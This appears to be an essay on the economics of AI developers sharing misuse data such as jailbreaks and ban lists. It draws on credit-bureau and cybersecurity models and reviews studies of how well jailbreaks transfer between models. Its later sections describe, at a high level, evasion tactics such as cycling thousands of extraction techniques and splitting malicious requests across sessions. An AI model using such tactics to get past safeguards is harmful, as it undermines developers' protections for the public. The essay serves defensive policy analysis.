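Developers cannot ban an attacker from a model that runs on the attacker's own machine. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions a surveillance system that also ran on local models, so banning the Claude account behind it did not affect the deployed system. Two developers that share data can keep such a user off both their products and count that as a success even though the surveillance continues.

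### A model without prices

The following two-developer model, with invented numbers, is this reference's own illustration. A finds an item of misuse data, fixes its own product, and decides whether to give the item to B. Five quantities determine what happens to their profits:

- τ (tau) is the transfer rate, the chance that the item also exposes B and that B would not have fixed the problem unaided.
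- h is the loss B avoids if it can fix the problem before it causes a failure.
- e is the spillover loss, the harm B's failure would do to A, for example by bringing new regulation down on both.
- d is the diversion gain, the business A would win if B failed.
- c is the leakage cost, what A loses because the item reveals trade secrets, customers or capabilities, or creates legal risk.

If A shares an item, it prevents a failure at B with probability τ. A then avoids losing e but gives up d. A pays c whether or not the item is useful. A's profit therefore changes by τ(e − d) − c, B's by τh, and their combined profit by τ(h + e − d) − c.

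Suppose τ = 0.5, h = 10, e = 3 and d = 5. A narrow item, such as one jailbreak prompt without the conversation around it, has a leakage cost of 1. A raw log containing the same prompt, the customer's files and the model's answers has a leakage cost of 8.

| What A gives B | Change for A | Change for B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A narrow item (c = 1) | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| A raw log (c = 8) | −9 | +5 | −4 |

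Giving B the narrow item is jointly rational because B gains more than A loses, but A would refuse to do it for nothing. If each developer has one narrow item and they swap, each loses 2 and gains 5, and so ends up 3 better off. If they also swap one raw log each, each loses 4 on that exchange and ends up 1 worse off than if they had shared nothing.

This is the pattern Gradwohl and Tennenholtz found for customer data, in which pooling hurts both firms and a selective swap helps both. It arises here because a raw log reveals much more than a narrow item does without protecting the recipient any better. The sharing rule therefore changes from the customer model, where a firm should share data on the customers who make wasted trips to it. Here, the developers should share any item whose loss from leakage is below τ(h + e − d), which is 4 with these numbers. The raw log would fail that test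 even if the attack were certain to work on B, because the benefit would then be 8, which only equals the loss from leakage. Deleting the customer's files and the model's answers could turn the log into a narrow item.

The pattern depends on the numbers, so it's worth changing them one at a time.

| Change to the example | A gives one narrow item | Each swaps a narrow item | Each swaps a narrow item and a raw log |
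|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | +3 | −1 |
| Spillover loss e rises from 3 to 8 | +0.5 | +5.5 | +4 |
| Diversion gain d rises from 5 to 12 | −5.5 | −0.5 | −8 |
| Recipient gains 8 from each raw log's know-how | −2 | +3 | +7 |
| Transfer rate τ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | −1.4 | +0.6 | −5.8 |

(The first column shows A's change in profit. The other two show the change for each developer.)

### Whether a rival's failure helps or hurts

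If e is 8, A gains 0.5 by giving B the narrow item and getting nothing in return. With the other numbers unchanged, A gains from doing this whenever e is above 7. Microsoft's decision to tell other vendors about Crescendo would make commercial sense in that case, although Microsoft may have had other motives. Pooling everything is then better for both developers than sharing nothing, but still worse than swapping only the narrow items.

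The suspension of Fable 5 shows that h can be large, even for a jailbreak that the developer considers minor. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull the model. The export controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for everyone and did not restore it until July 1. The controls also covered Anthropic's own foreign-born staff, many of whom, Axios reported, needed the models for their work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology sectors.

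OpenAI was the obvious company to gain from the order against Fable 5, because GPT-5.5 became the best model that customers could use, as The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark* pointed out. But two weeks later, OpenAI had to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to about 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

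The evidence that OpenAI suffered a spillover loss from Anthropic's jailbreak is weak. A source told Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 itself had "Mythos-like" capability, and that OpenAI had been working with them on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. The restrictions might therefore have come without the jailbreak. They were also brief. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that the administration had lifted them. The episode doesn't settle whether e or d was larger for OpenAI, and there are no published figures on how many customers switched.

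Amazon's position was different because it resells Claude. Its own models might win business if Claude failed, but its cloud business loses sales whenever Claude is offline. A company that resells a rival's model has a larger e than one that only competes with it, and should be more willing to give that rival a jailbreak without charge.

Customers sometimes leave one developer for another over trust. In early 2026, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store during a boycott over an OpenAI contract, which OpenAI's chief executive later called "opportunistic and sloppy". The boycott wasn't about a safety failure, and Fortune (2026) cautioned that consumer downloads don't show whether programmers were abandoning OpenAI's coding product. But the episode suggests that d can be well above zero when customers blame one company rather than the whole industry.

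Researchers have had longer to collect evidence on computer security breaches. *Information security breaches and IT security investments* examined 118 breaches between 2010 and 2017 and found that investors tended to treat a breach at one firm as an opportunity for its competitors. That would mean d is usually larger than e, at least according to investors. But after criminals stole customer data from the American retailer Target, other retailers' shares also did badly, particularly those of retailers similar to Target.

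AI may be closer to the Target case, because many people don't distinguish between one AI system and another. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) tests whether people who see one AI act immorally then think worse of AIs as a group. Its subtitle, "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One", indicates that they do. But the paper measures moral judgments, and a person can think badly of all AIs while continuing to pay for one.

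Economic theory puts some limits on d. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models competing firms that build products on the same AI model and bear costs when it makes mistakes. A firm's profit falls with its own safety costs and rises with its rivals'. With two equal firms, a small rise in one firm's costs raises the other's profit by γ/2 times the first firm's loss, where γ runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. The gain is therefore at most half the loss. The illustration's 5 and 10 are at that limit, so the example gives a somewhat pessimistic estimate of A's willingness to share.

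If a failure is big enough to drive B out of the market, A becomes a monopolist. In Tsoy's formula, A then gains more than B loses if γ is above about 0.83, and a quarter more if their products are identical. The table row where d is 12 represents such a case. Even swapping narrow items leaves both developers worse off there, because each would earn more on average by letting the other fail, taking its customers and charging monopoly prices. Tsoy's model is about everyday errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, but a catastrophe would probably also make e much larger.

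The closest earlier model suggests the opposite. In *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) study two competing firms that choose how much to invest in security, how much security information to share, and what to charge. They find that sharing is worth more to firms whose products are close substitutes, the same firms for which Tsoy's formula gives the largest diversion gain.

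The disagreement comes from what each model assumes about customers. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, sharing makes both products more secure, which makes customers more willing to buy either one. Both firms can then charge more, and each benefits from the other's higher price, especially if their products are similar. This price effect raises profits, whereas pooling customer data lowers them. Whether it would apply to AI depends on how much buyers care about jailbreaks. A bank choosing an AI model for its call centre might care a lot, while a student using a chatbot for essays might prefer one with fewer safeguards.

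### What leaks, and who gains from it

Gal-Or and Ghose give two examples of leakage costs, both involving CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collected reports of security flaws. In January 2003, the security company NGSS cut ties with CERT, claiming that it had passed NGSS's reports to third parties who might be competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted them to a public mailing list. Both leaks happened at the intermediary, so a developer can incur a leakage cost even if the rival it meant to help does nothing wrong. Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that a firm's leakage cost falls as the other firm shares more. If that is right, leakage costs are lower in a swap than in two separate gifts, and the +3 in the illustration is slightly too low.

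Even a warning with no technical detail can suggest to rivals how advanced a developer is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that can publish proof that it has found a dangerous capability. The proof helps defenders, but advanced projects find such capabilities more often, so a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up its own research. The most advanced developers have the most to lose from this and stay silent more often. To show how little it takes to provoke a rival, Ding cites OpenAI's own account of its work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. By that account, OpenAI launched a targeted effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

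Ding's most awkward result is that larger rewards for sharing can set off more races. Suppose rivals speed up after half of all warnings, and a government then raises the reward for issuing one by half. Developers issue 50% more warnings, but rivals now speed up after 75% of them, so the number of warnings that set off a race more than doubles. The larger reward would lead more advanced developers to issue warnings, which makes it more worthwhile for rivals to speed up in response. That response then discourages some of these developers from warning. If something similar happened between A and B, paying A to offset its loss of 2 would increase the harm from leakage that made the payment necessary. Ding also finds that adding a narrower confidential channel sharply reduces the chance that each public warning leads a rival to speed up.

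The recipient could also benefit from leakage by using the model answers in a raw log for distillation. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists distillation as a type of misuse alongside scams and weapons development, and the only case in the report involving its Fable or Mythos-class models was illicit distillation. A developer that pooled its raw logs would therefore be giving rivals the same kind of model answers that it bans others for taking.

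Suppose the recipient of each raw log gains 8 from the know-how in it, as much as the giver loses. The leakage then only moves profit from one developer to the other, and in an equal swap it cancels out. Each developer gains 7 from swapping both kinds of item, compared with 3 from swapping narrow items alone. Contrary to premise 1, indiscriminate pooling is then better for both.

Even if the recipient gains less than the full 8, pooling beats sharing nothing when its gain is more than 1, and beats the selective swap when its gain is more than 4. So pooling leaves the developers worse off than sharing nothing only if at least seven-eighths of what one loses is something the other doesn't gain. That might happen if customers discovered that their conversations had gone to a competitor and stopped using both products, or if a court fined both companies. Know-how is different, because a rival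 can use whatever it learns from a log.

Hotelling's street also suggests that an equal exchange of know-how needn't lower profits. If both firms' products improve by the same amount, no customer has a reason to switch, neither firm can raise its price, and all the benefit goes to the customers. But if the exchange makes the products more alike, the firms will compete harder on price, and some of what each firm loses will go to customers instead of to its rival. Pooling would then hurt developers for much the same reason as in Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's model, although customers would have little reason to object.

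Model answers could also spread further than the two developers intend. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A leaked log could therefore help create an unguarded model, which misusers turn to when they are blocked elsewhere. Most of the resulting harm would not reduce either developer's profit.

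### When one developer has more to give

An even swap requires both developers to have about the same amount to offer. Suppose A has 30 narrow items and B has 10, and they exchange everything. A loses 60 by giving and gains 50 by receiving, so it ends up 10 worse off, while B ends up 130 better off. A would refuse the swap even though the two developers together would gain 120.

In general, a developer gains from swapping all its narrow items only if it holds no more than 2.5 times as many as the other developer, because it gains 5 for each item it receives and loses 2 for each one it gives. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz's limit for customer data is a factor of three, but the similarity is a coincidence. Their limit comes from the prices on the shared stretch of the street, while the limit here is τh / (c + τ(d − e)), which depends on every number in the example.

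A could share only 25 items, where it breaks even and B gains 105, but this wastes the protection in the other five, which are worth 3 each to the pair. Or B could pay A at least 10 for the whole set and still be far ahead. Gradwohl and Tennenholtz note that companies already sell data to competitors, though they don't quite call it that. An advertiser that buys a campaign through an ad exchange also gets reports on groups of consumers. It can use these reports when bidding for ads on other platforms, including some where the exchange is one of its competitors.

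Jailbreaks are harder to sell because A can't prove that a prompt works on B's model without showing B the prompt or attacking B's model. Once B has seen the prompt, it has no reason to pay. B also can't easily tell whether A is selling its best jailbreaks or ones it was about to publish anyway. A flat membership fee would avoid haggling over each item, but A would then have little reason to contribute anything good.

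The acceptable imbalance also shrinks as the transfer rate falls. If one item in five exposes the recipient, receiving an item is worth 2 and giving one loses 1.4, so a swap benefits both developers only if neither holds more than about 1.4 times as many items as the other. Below one in eight, even an equal swap of narrow items leaves both worse off.

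## What banks and security teams show about sharing data on bad actors

Banks and computer security teams shared data on people they wanted to keep out long before frontier developers existed. Their data resemble misuse data more closely than the customer locations in Hotelling's model do. A bank loses money on a borrower who defaults, and two companies that use the same firewall share its weaknesses, much as two AI models may be vulnerable to the same jailbreak. Economists have modelled both kinds of sharing, and their models can be checked against the record of each.

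### Why rival banks share at all

*Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models banks whose customers move around. Each bank knows which local borrowers are good risks but knows nothing about newcomers, whose old banks know them well. As an invented example, suppose 100 newcomers each want to borrow $100, and 80 of them will repay. A bank that can't tell them apart has to ask each for $125 back to break even. If the old banks share what they know, the new bank can lend to only the 80 good borrowers and ask each for $100 back.

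Sharing reduces defaults, but it could raise or lower the amount of lending. In this example, the bank makes 80 loans instead of 100. But if the good borrowers couldn't afford to repay $125, they wouldn't have applied without sharing, and the bank would have lent to nobody because only bad borrowers remained. Sharing would then raise the number of loans from zero to 80.

Competition can discourage banks from sharing data. A bank that alone knows a customer is reliable can charge her slightly less than an uninformed rival would, perhaps $124, and keep the difference. Once the rival knows too, the price falls towards $100. Jappelli and Pagano (2000) explain in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* that where new lenders can enter freely, a bank that pools its records with other members of a credit bureau helps those new lenders compete against it. This is the same loss from pooling as in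 the Hotelling's street example.

Customer mobility, by contrast, encourages banks to share, because the more people move, the more often a bank meets applicants whom only another bank knows. *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing* (Jappelli and Pagano, 2005) reports comparatively heavy use of credit reports in countries where people often move house, including Canada, Sweden and the United States. AI users can switch products in minutes, so by the same reasoning developers should want to share. They also risk less than banks do, because a bank that shares credit data helps rivals identify its good customers. A list of banned scammers wouldn't do that, although raw logs might.

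Banks also share data to limit a borrower's total debt. If a bank and a credit card company don't know they are lending to the same person, that person can build up more debt than either would have allowed. Lenders can prevent this by telling each other how much they have lent. Misuse operations that use several AI companies' models pose a similar problem. But to spot a whole operation, developers might have to share data on activity that looks harmless by itself, which is far more revealing than a list of bans.

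### When sharing less disciplines borrowers more

Lenders call records of missed payments "black" information and other details, such as a borrower's income or employment, "white" information. *Sharing Default Information as a Borrower Discipline Device* (Padilla and Pagano, 1999) shows that sharing only black information can make borrowers more careful than sharing both.

In their model, two banks compete over two periods. Only some borrowers are able, and at first neither bank can tell which. An able borrower chooses how much effort to put into her project, and more effort makes success more likely. The others make no effort and always default. Borrowers can borrow again after a default. By the second period, each bank has learned which of its own customers are able, while its rival knows only what the bank has told it. The rate at which that rival could profitably lend limits what the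 bank can charge.

Suppose that 90% of borrowers are able, that their projects succeed 80% of the time, and that a successful project turns a $100 loan into $200. Suppose also that a bank only needs to recover the $100 on average. If effort stays fixed, an able borrower's second loan costs her the following amounts, which she pays only if her second project succeeds:

| What the banks share | If she repaid her first loan | If she defaulted on it |
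|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $139 | $139 |
| Defaults only | $125 | $194 |
| Defaults and ability | $125 | $125 |

When the banks share only records of defaults, an outside bank can't distinguish an able borrower who was unlucky from one who was never going to repay. A default therefore adds $69 to the price of the able borrower's next loan, so she works harder to avoid it. If the banks also share her ability, the outside bank attributes the default to bad luck. The penalty disappears, and she has no more reason to make an effort than if the banks had shared nothing.

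The result depends on some strong assumptions. Banks in the model compete so hard for new customers that they make no profit under any of the three arrangements, so the benefits of better discipline go to able borrowers. In Padilla and Pagano's earlier model, from 1997, each bank has private knowledge of its borrowers from the start. Sharing information about borrowers' ability does encourage effort in that model, because borrowers know that competition will stop their own bank from overcharging them later. So the case for sharing only defaults is weaker where lenders have captive customers.

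If the penalty for default is very large, able borrowers put in more effort than their projects are worth. Padilla and Pagano show that banks can correct this by identifying a random fraction of their able customers to other banks. Each able borrower then has some chance that other banks will overlook a default. In the example, the penalty adds about $56 to the reward for effort, and it would have to add more than $264 before borrowers put in too much.

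*Information Sharing Among Banks About Borrowers* reaches a related conclusion from a different model, in which good borrowers pay the lowest interest when banks share only a blacklist. Far-sighted banks also prefer a blacklist if bad borrowers are a substantial proportion of the total, but choose full sharing if bad borrowers are few. This condition is hard to apply to AI because misusers are presumably a small minority of users, but one of them can do far more damage than someone who misses a loan payment.

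A 1999 survey found credit bureaus in 30 countries. Bureaus in all 30 pooled data on defaults, but those in only 18 also pooled other information about borrowers. Padilla and Pagano suggest that this may be because a default is easier to verify than a bank's opinion of a customer. A bank has a reason to lie about its best customers, because rivals won't try to win customers they think badly of.

### Whether misusers respond as borrowers do

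*A Decomposition of Screening and Incentive Effects in Credit Information Systems* (2004) separates two effects of a credit bureau. Lenders get better at turning away bad risks (screening), and borrowers behave better because future lenders will see their record (incentives). The screening effect should carry over to AI, since a developer can block a known scam group whether or not the group changes its behavior.

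It is more doubtful that sharing data would discourage misuse the way it discourages default. A borrower usually has one legal identity and expects to need credit again, but a scam group can open accounts under new names or switch to a model that runs on its own computers. The attackers who used stolen access keys put their victims' records at risk instead of their own. Such groups resemble the hopeless borrowers in Padilla and Pagano's model, who default no matter what the banks share.

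People with more to lose, such as security researchers who test models for a living, might be more careful if a ban at one developer could lead to bans at all of them. They might even stop asking legitimate questions about malware. Developers could soften the penalty by telling each other when a flagged account belongs to a verified researcher, much as banks share some white information. They would also need a way to correct mistakes. Unlike a missed payment, which is a matter of record, a flag is a judgement by a classifier or a reviewer, and sharing it could spread one company's error to the others.

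The evidence from credit markets doesn't settle how strong the incentive effect is, even for borrowers. Jappelli and Pagano report that countries with well-established sharing have more bank lending relative to the size of their economies and lower credit risk, but *The Effect of Borrower Information Sharing on Delinquencies* describes their 2002 cross-country research as mixed evidence on defaults. Comparisons between countries can't easily separate the effect of a credit bureau from other differences between them. Jappelli and Pagano also point out that sharing may lead banks to accept riskier borrowers, so the average default rate could rise even if each person became more likely to repay. A developer that trusted a shared ban list might likewise open a risky feature to more people.

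### Free-riding on a partner's security work

In computer security, unlike in lending, a company has to spend money to discover most of what it could share. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models how sharing affects that spending. Each of two firms chooses its security budget, x, to minimise P × L + x, where P is the chance of a breach and L is the loss from one. P falls as the firm spends more and as its partner shares more information.

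In the simplest version, a dollar of the partner's spending protects the firm as well as s dollars of its own, where s is the fraction the partner shares. If two identical firms would each spend x* alone, each spends x*/(1 + s) when both share. Suppose x* is $9 million and s is one half. Each firm then spends $6 million and gets another $3 million worth of protection from its partner, so both are as secure as before.

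| Who shares half of its security work | Firm 1 spends | Firm 2 spends |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | $9m | $9m |
| Both firms | $6m | $6m |
| Only firm 2 | $4.5m | $9m |

The last row shows why the arrangement may not hold. If firm 1 takes firm 2's information and gives nothing back, firm 2 has to do all its own security work. That leaves firm 2 with more to share, and firm 1 saves another $1.5 million. Firm 2 has no reason to go on sharing with a partner like that, and when Gordon and colleagues let each firm choose how much to share, they conclude that both share nothing. (Their formal statement of this result has a sign the wrong way round, but the proof and the explanation are clear that a firm's costs rise with its own sharing.)

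This obstacle differs from those in the two-developer model. Gordon and colleagues assume that neither firm gains customers when the other has a breach, and they leave out leakage costs. Even so, giving information away hurts the giver, because the recipient puts less effort into its own security and then has less to give back. A developer that received a steady supply of jailbreaks from its rivals might likewise cut its own testing team.

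Enforced sharing always lowers each firm's total expected cost, but it doesn't always make the firms more secure. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a breach, P, is 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where x is the firm's own spending and y is what its partner contributes. If the loss from a breach, L, is 100 and y rises from 0 to 3, the firm cuts its spending from 9 to 4 and its chance of a breach still falls from 10% to 5%. In another example, with a different formula for P, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because it saves more than the increase in its expected losses. The people whose data it holds might be worse off, and most of the harm from AI misuse also falls on outsiders.

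Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for its partner's actual losses, minus a fixed amount equal to the losses expected if both had behaved ideally. Each firm would then care about both firms' losses. But whoever ran the scheme would need to know how likely each firm was to suffer a breach at every level of security spending, which seems hard to find out.

### When sharing and spending reinforce each other

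Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, when one firm shares more or spends more on security, the other responds by doing more of both. The difference comes from customers, who trust a firm more when they know that it learns from its rival. A firm's demand changes by:

own security spending − k × rival's spending + spillover × rival's spending × fraction the rival shares − leakage cost

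Here k measures how many customers a firm loses when its rival becomes more secure. The two firms' efforts reinforce each other when k is small enough, and any value below b₂/2b₁ is small enough, where b₁ is the number of sales a firm loses when it raises its own price by $1 and b₂ is the number it gains when its rival does. The spillover also has to be positive. If customers don't care whether a firm learns from its rival, neither firm shares anything.

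The same two numbers determine how competition changes the incentive to share. For a given level of spending, a firm shares until the extra demand it creates for its rival, after allowing for the rival's lower leakage cost, equals 2b₁/b₂ times its own extra leakage cost. The multiplier appears because the firm gains from sharing only through its rival's higher price. If the products are only loosely related and b₂ is a tenth of b₁, the multiplier is 20, so even a small risk of leakage prevents sharing. If the products are nearly identical, it falls to about 2. It never falls to 1, the weight leakage would have if firms cared only about the total effect on demand, so firms share too little even in a very competitive market.

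Gal-Or and Ghose find that two firms share more information when they set their security spending and sharing jointly, to maximise their combined profit, than when they decide separately, though still less than is best for society. Customers gain from these joint decisions only if the firms don't also coordinate their prices.

The incentive to share weakens if security costs grow with sales, because sharing then lowers the rival's cost per sale and lets it cut its price. A classifier that checks every AI request costs more to run as usage grows, so a developer that shared a cheaper design would lower its rival's cost of serving each customer. Sharing a jailbreak wouldn't lower that cost, and might raise the rival's costs if it led to extra checks.

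### Automated sharing and its missing contributors

The US government has run a large test of security sharing since 2016. Its free Automated Indicator Sharing programme, or AIS, passes technical signs of cyberattacks, and measures for stopping them, between computers at government agencies and private companies. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives these figures:

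| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The big swings in volume come from individual contributors. A federal agency that had supplied about 9 million items stopped in 2022. FedScoop reported that the agency had "unspecified security concerns" about moving information from its own system to AIS. A private cybersecurity platform joined in March 2024 and provided 89% of that year's items in the collection open to all participants. Other members might leave with little effect on the total, which is roughly what free-riding would look like. But companies could also have left because the data weren't worth processing, and the figures don't show which explanation is right.

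AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. If it cost the same in 2023, the government paid about $11 per item that year and just over $1 in 2024. The cost per item fell because one contributor joined, not because the information became ten times more valuable. An earlier review, DHS OIG (2022), found limited progress in improving the overall quality of the information. Department of Energy officials complained of "information-sharing fatigue" from the number of indicators, although DOE OIG (2026) identified no effect on how much the department shared.

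AIS restricts what is shared about people, though not the volume of data. Participants must remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat, and a private contributor's identity goes to other federal agencies only if the contributor consents. These rules reduce the harm from leaks. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) recorded no notices of failure to remove personal information in 2023 and 2024. It also concluded that sharing had improved over those two years, through channels that included email and meetings as well as AIS.

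It is unclear whether AIS prevents many attacks. The private participants who spoke to DHS OIG called it useful, but only 10 of the 135 participants the office approached gave feedback, and none of the 10 was a federal agency. The review was meant to examine policies, participation and timeliness. A study of whether AIS reduces harm would need to compare attacks on similar organisations with and without access to the data.

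In November 2023, the Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child sexual abuse, launched Lantern, which is closer to what AI developers might want. Member companies share signals, such as email addresses, usernames and keywords, linked to violations of their child-safety rules. A signal is only a lead, and the company receiving it investigates under its own rules before acting. Companies can therefore alert each other to suspected offenders without sharing all their data on a user.

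During Lantern's pilot, the file-hosting company Mega shared web addresses that Meta used to find and remove more than 10,000 Facebook profiles, pages and Instagram accounts. This is better evidence of usefulness than a count of indicators shared, because it shows that Meta acted on the data. It doesn't show whether the sharing reduced abuse, since Meta might have found some of the accounts anyway and offenders can open new ones.

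### What to expect from AI developers

The experience of lenders and of Lantern suggests that developers will most easily agree to share narrow signals about users they have already banned. These signals reveal little about good customers, and recipients can check them against their own logs. The experience of AIS suggests that a target for the number of items shared would be a mistake, since one member could meet it alone. In a group as small as the Frontier Model Forum, most of the shared data could also disappear if the biggest contributor left.

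Developers may find it harder than banks to stop members of a sharing group from withholding data. Credit bureaus threaten to cut off any lender that withholds records or supplies inaccurate ones. A borrower whose bank misreports her has a reason to complain, and courts can check her file. But nobody outside a developer knows which jailbreaks its staff have found. An independent tester could report a new jailbreak to one member and see whether it reached the others, but this would only check whether the member shares reports from outsiders.

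Developers also have less of their own money at stake than banks do. A bank that fails to screen its borrowers loses what it lent them, but when a developer fails to stop a romance scam, the victims bear most of the loss. An economic model that counts only companies' losses will therefore understate how much sharing the public needs.

Free-riding may be less of a problem for AI developers than for security teams. A firm can often block a shared network address at once, but a developer that receives a jailbreak still has to build a defence and test how many harmless requests it blocks. Less of the giver's work carries over, so s is smaller. In the simplest version of Gordon and colleagues' model, the extra saving from taking without giving is s times the saving from an honest exchange. If s is a half, an honest exchange saves each firm $3 million and cheating saves another $1.5 million. If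 s is a fifth, those savings fall to $1.5 million and $300,000, so even a modest penalty would deter cheating.

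## How much one developer's data protect another

With the numbers in the two-developer model, swapping narrow items is worthwhile only if the transfer rate, τ, is above 0.125. The rate depends on how often an attack on A's model also works on B's, and on how often B would have fixed the problem anyway. If 60% of attacks carry over and B would have fixed half of those anyway, τ is 0.3. B must also turn A's warning into a working defence. If its fix stops only 80% of attempts, the warning is as useful as one with a τ of 0.24 and a perfect fix.

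### Whether jailbreaks carry over

Early jailbreaks often worked on models other than the ones they were developed against. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), prompts that researchers generated automatically against two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, also worked more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude-1, and more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5. Those models are now several generations old.

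The most controlled recent measurement, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), uses much smaller models. It compared 150 models with a billion parameters each. Chang and colleagues used 25 mixtures of training data and ran pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, three separate times on each mixture. They then made two versions of each pretrained model by giving it the same safety training with the examples in a different order. They tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts on each model, 20 times per prompt, and called a jailbreak reliable if the model failed to refuse in at least 90% of those attempts.

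| What the two models share | Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the other model | Success on the other model, relative to the first, of the first model's most effective tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Data and pretraining run | 75.0% | 99.4% |
| Data only | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Neither | 58.7% | 91.9% |

The setup in the bottom row most closely resembles two rival developers. Its result is only slightly worse than the one in the row above, so training on the same data adds little if the pretraining runs are separate.

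The two columns look very different because the first has a sharp cutoff. If a prompt works 18 times out of 20 on one model and 17 times on the other, it counts as not carrying over. The developer of the second model would still want to know about it, because an attacker can try again. The 59% figure therefore understates how many prompts would matter to that developer.

The figure could also be too high for frontier models. All 150 models had the same size, architecture and safety training, which is not true of Claude and Gemini. They were also easy to break. Chang and colleagues' automatic judge labeled the average jailbreak attempt as getting past a refusal 53% of the time, though they put the true rate at about 28% after checking its labels by hand. Some of the prompts that carried over would therefore have worked on almost any model in the study, and others may only appear to have carried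 over because the judge missed a refusal. Even when a small model agrees to help, it may produce nonsense that is useless to an attacker.

A ranking of jailbreaks transfers between models less well than the jailbreaks themselves. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates, reusable texts that attackers can wrap around different harmful requests. When two models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the same template worked best on both in only 27% of pairs. If one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on the other about a quarter of the time. A rule based on the giver's severity score may therefore put fixes in the wrong order for the recipient. The recipient should run the giver's jailbreaks on its own model before deciding which matter most.

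A might also prefer not to send B detailed success rates. With 50 randomly chosen prompts, Chang and colleagues could match a model to its pretraining run 98% of the time, out of 75 runs. Similar data from a frontier developer might reveal which of its products share a base model. (They tested this only on models with the same safety training recipe, so it may not work on commercial products.)

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what makes a jailbreak transfer from one model to another, using larger models. They ran 10,329 prompts on 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Their judge scored whether each answer would help an attacker, which is a better test than whether the model refused. They also gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and measured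 how closely each pair of models agreed on which instructions were similar.

A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good guide to whether it worked on another when the two models agreed closely, but only sometimes when they disagreed. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. These results could help a developer choose which jailbreaks to share and with whom, but they don't measure how often a jailbreak that works on one model also works on another. A single rate for all jailbreaks may not mean much anyway. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that different kinds of jailbreak change how a model internally represents harmfulness in different ways.

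Angell and colleagues also found that distillation makes jailbreaks transfer more easily from the copy to the original, even when the copy learns only from harmless answers. Anthropic reports that Alibaba used Claude's output to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. If the distillation result holds for models of that size, weaknesses in those Qwen models should be unusually informative about Claude, but Alibaba and Anthropic are unlikely to sign a sharing agreement.

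The best evidence on frontier models is FAR.AI's comparison of four models, in which the same attacks broke two but not the other two. So a jailbreak that beats strong safeguards probably has a good chance of beating weak ones, while one that beats weak safeguards is less likely to work against strong ones.

That affects whether developers will agree to swap. Suppose A has the stronger safeguards, so that 60% of A's jailbreaks also work against B but only 10% of B's work against A. With the other numbers from the two-developer model unchanged, an even swap of one narrow item each leaves B better off by 4.8 and A worse off by 1.2. Together they gain 3.6, but A would want payment to agree to the swap.

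### Blocking an attack after a warning

*Rapid Response* (2024) tested whether a developer could learn to block a type of jailbreak from a few examples. One of its methods retrains the filter that screens users' requests. This greatly reduced the success rate of attacks both like and unlike the examples, while the filter refused only modestly more harmless requests. An important step was automatically generating many variations on each example to give the filter more training data.

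If this works in practice, A could send B one or two examples, keep the rest of its data private, and still help protect B against more than those exact prompts. But real attackers adapt after a defender responds, unlike the fixed attacks in a benchmark.

The classifier Anthropic built after Amazon's report shows that a warning can lead to an effective fix in a deployed product. But Anthropic was defending its own model against an attack that Amazon's researchers had demonstrated on that model. A rival with the same report would have to start from different classifiers, and there are no published figures on how well the resulting fixes work.

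Persistent attackers can also search for what a defence has missed. Anthropic describes an AI developer that tried to extract Claude's private reasoning to train its own model. The developer sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, but the developer then used the few techniques that had worked in a much larger campaign. An attacker needs only one working technique, and a filter that stops 99.9% of techniques would still let through about 12 of 12,000.

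In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but did less well when he broke the work into smaller tasks and spread them over several sessions. Sharing one of the openly malicious requests would have done little to help a rival's classifier detect the version that worked.

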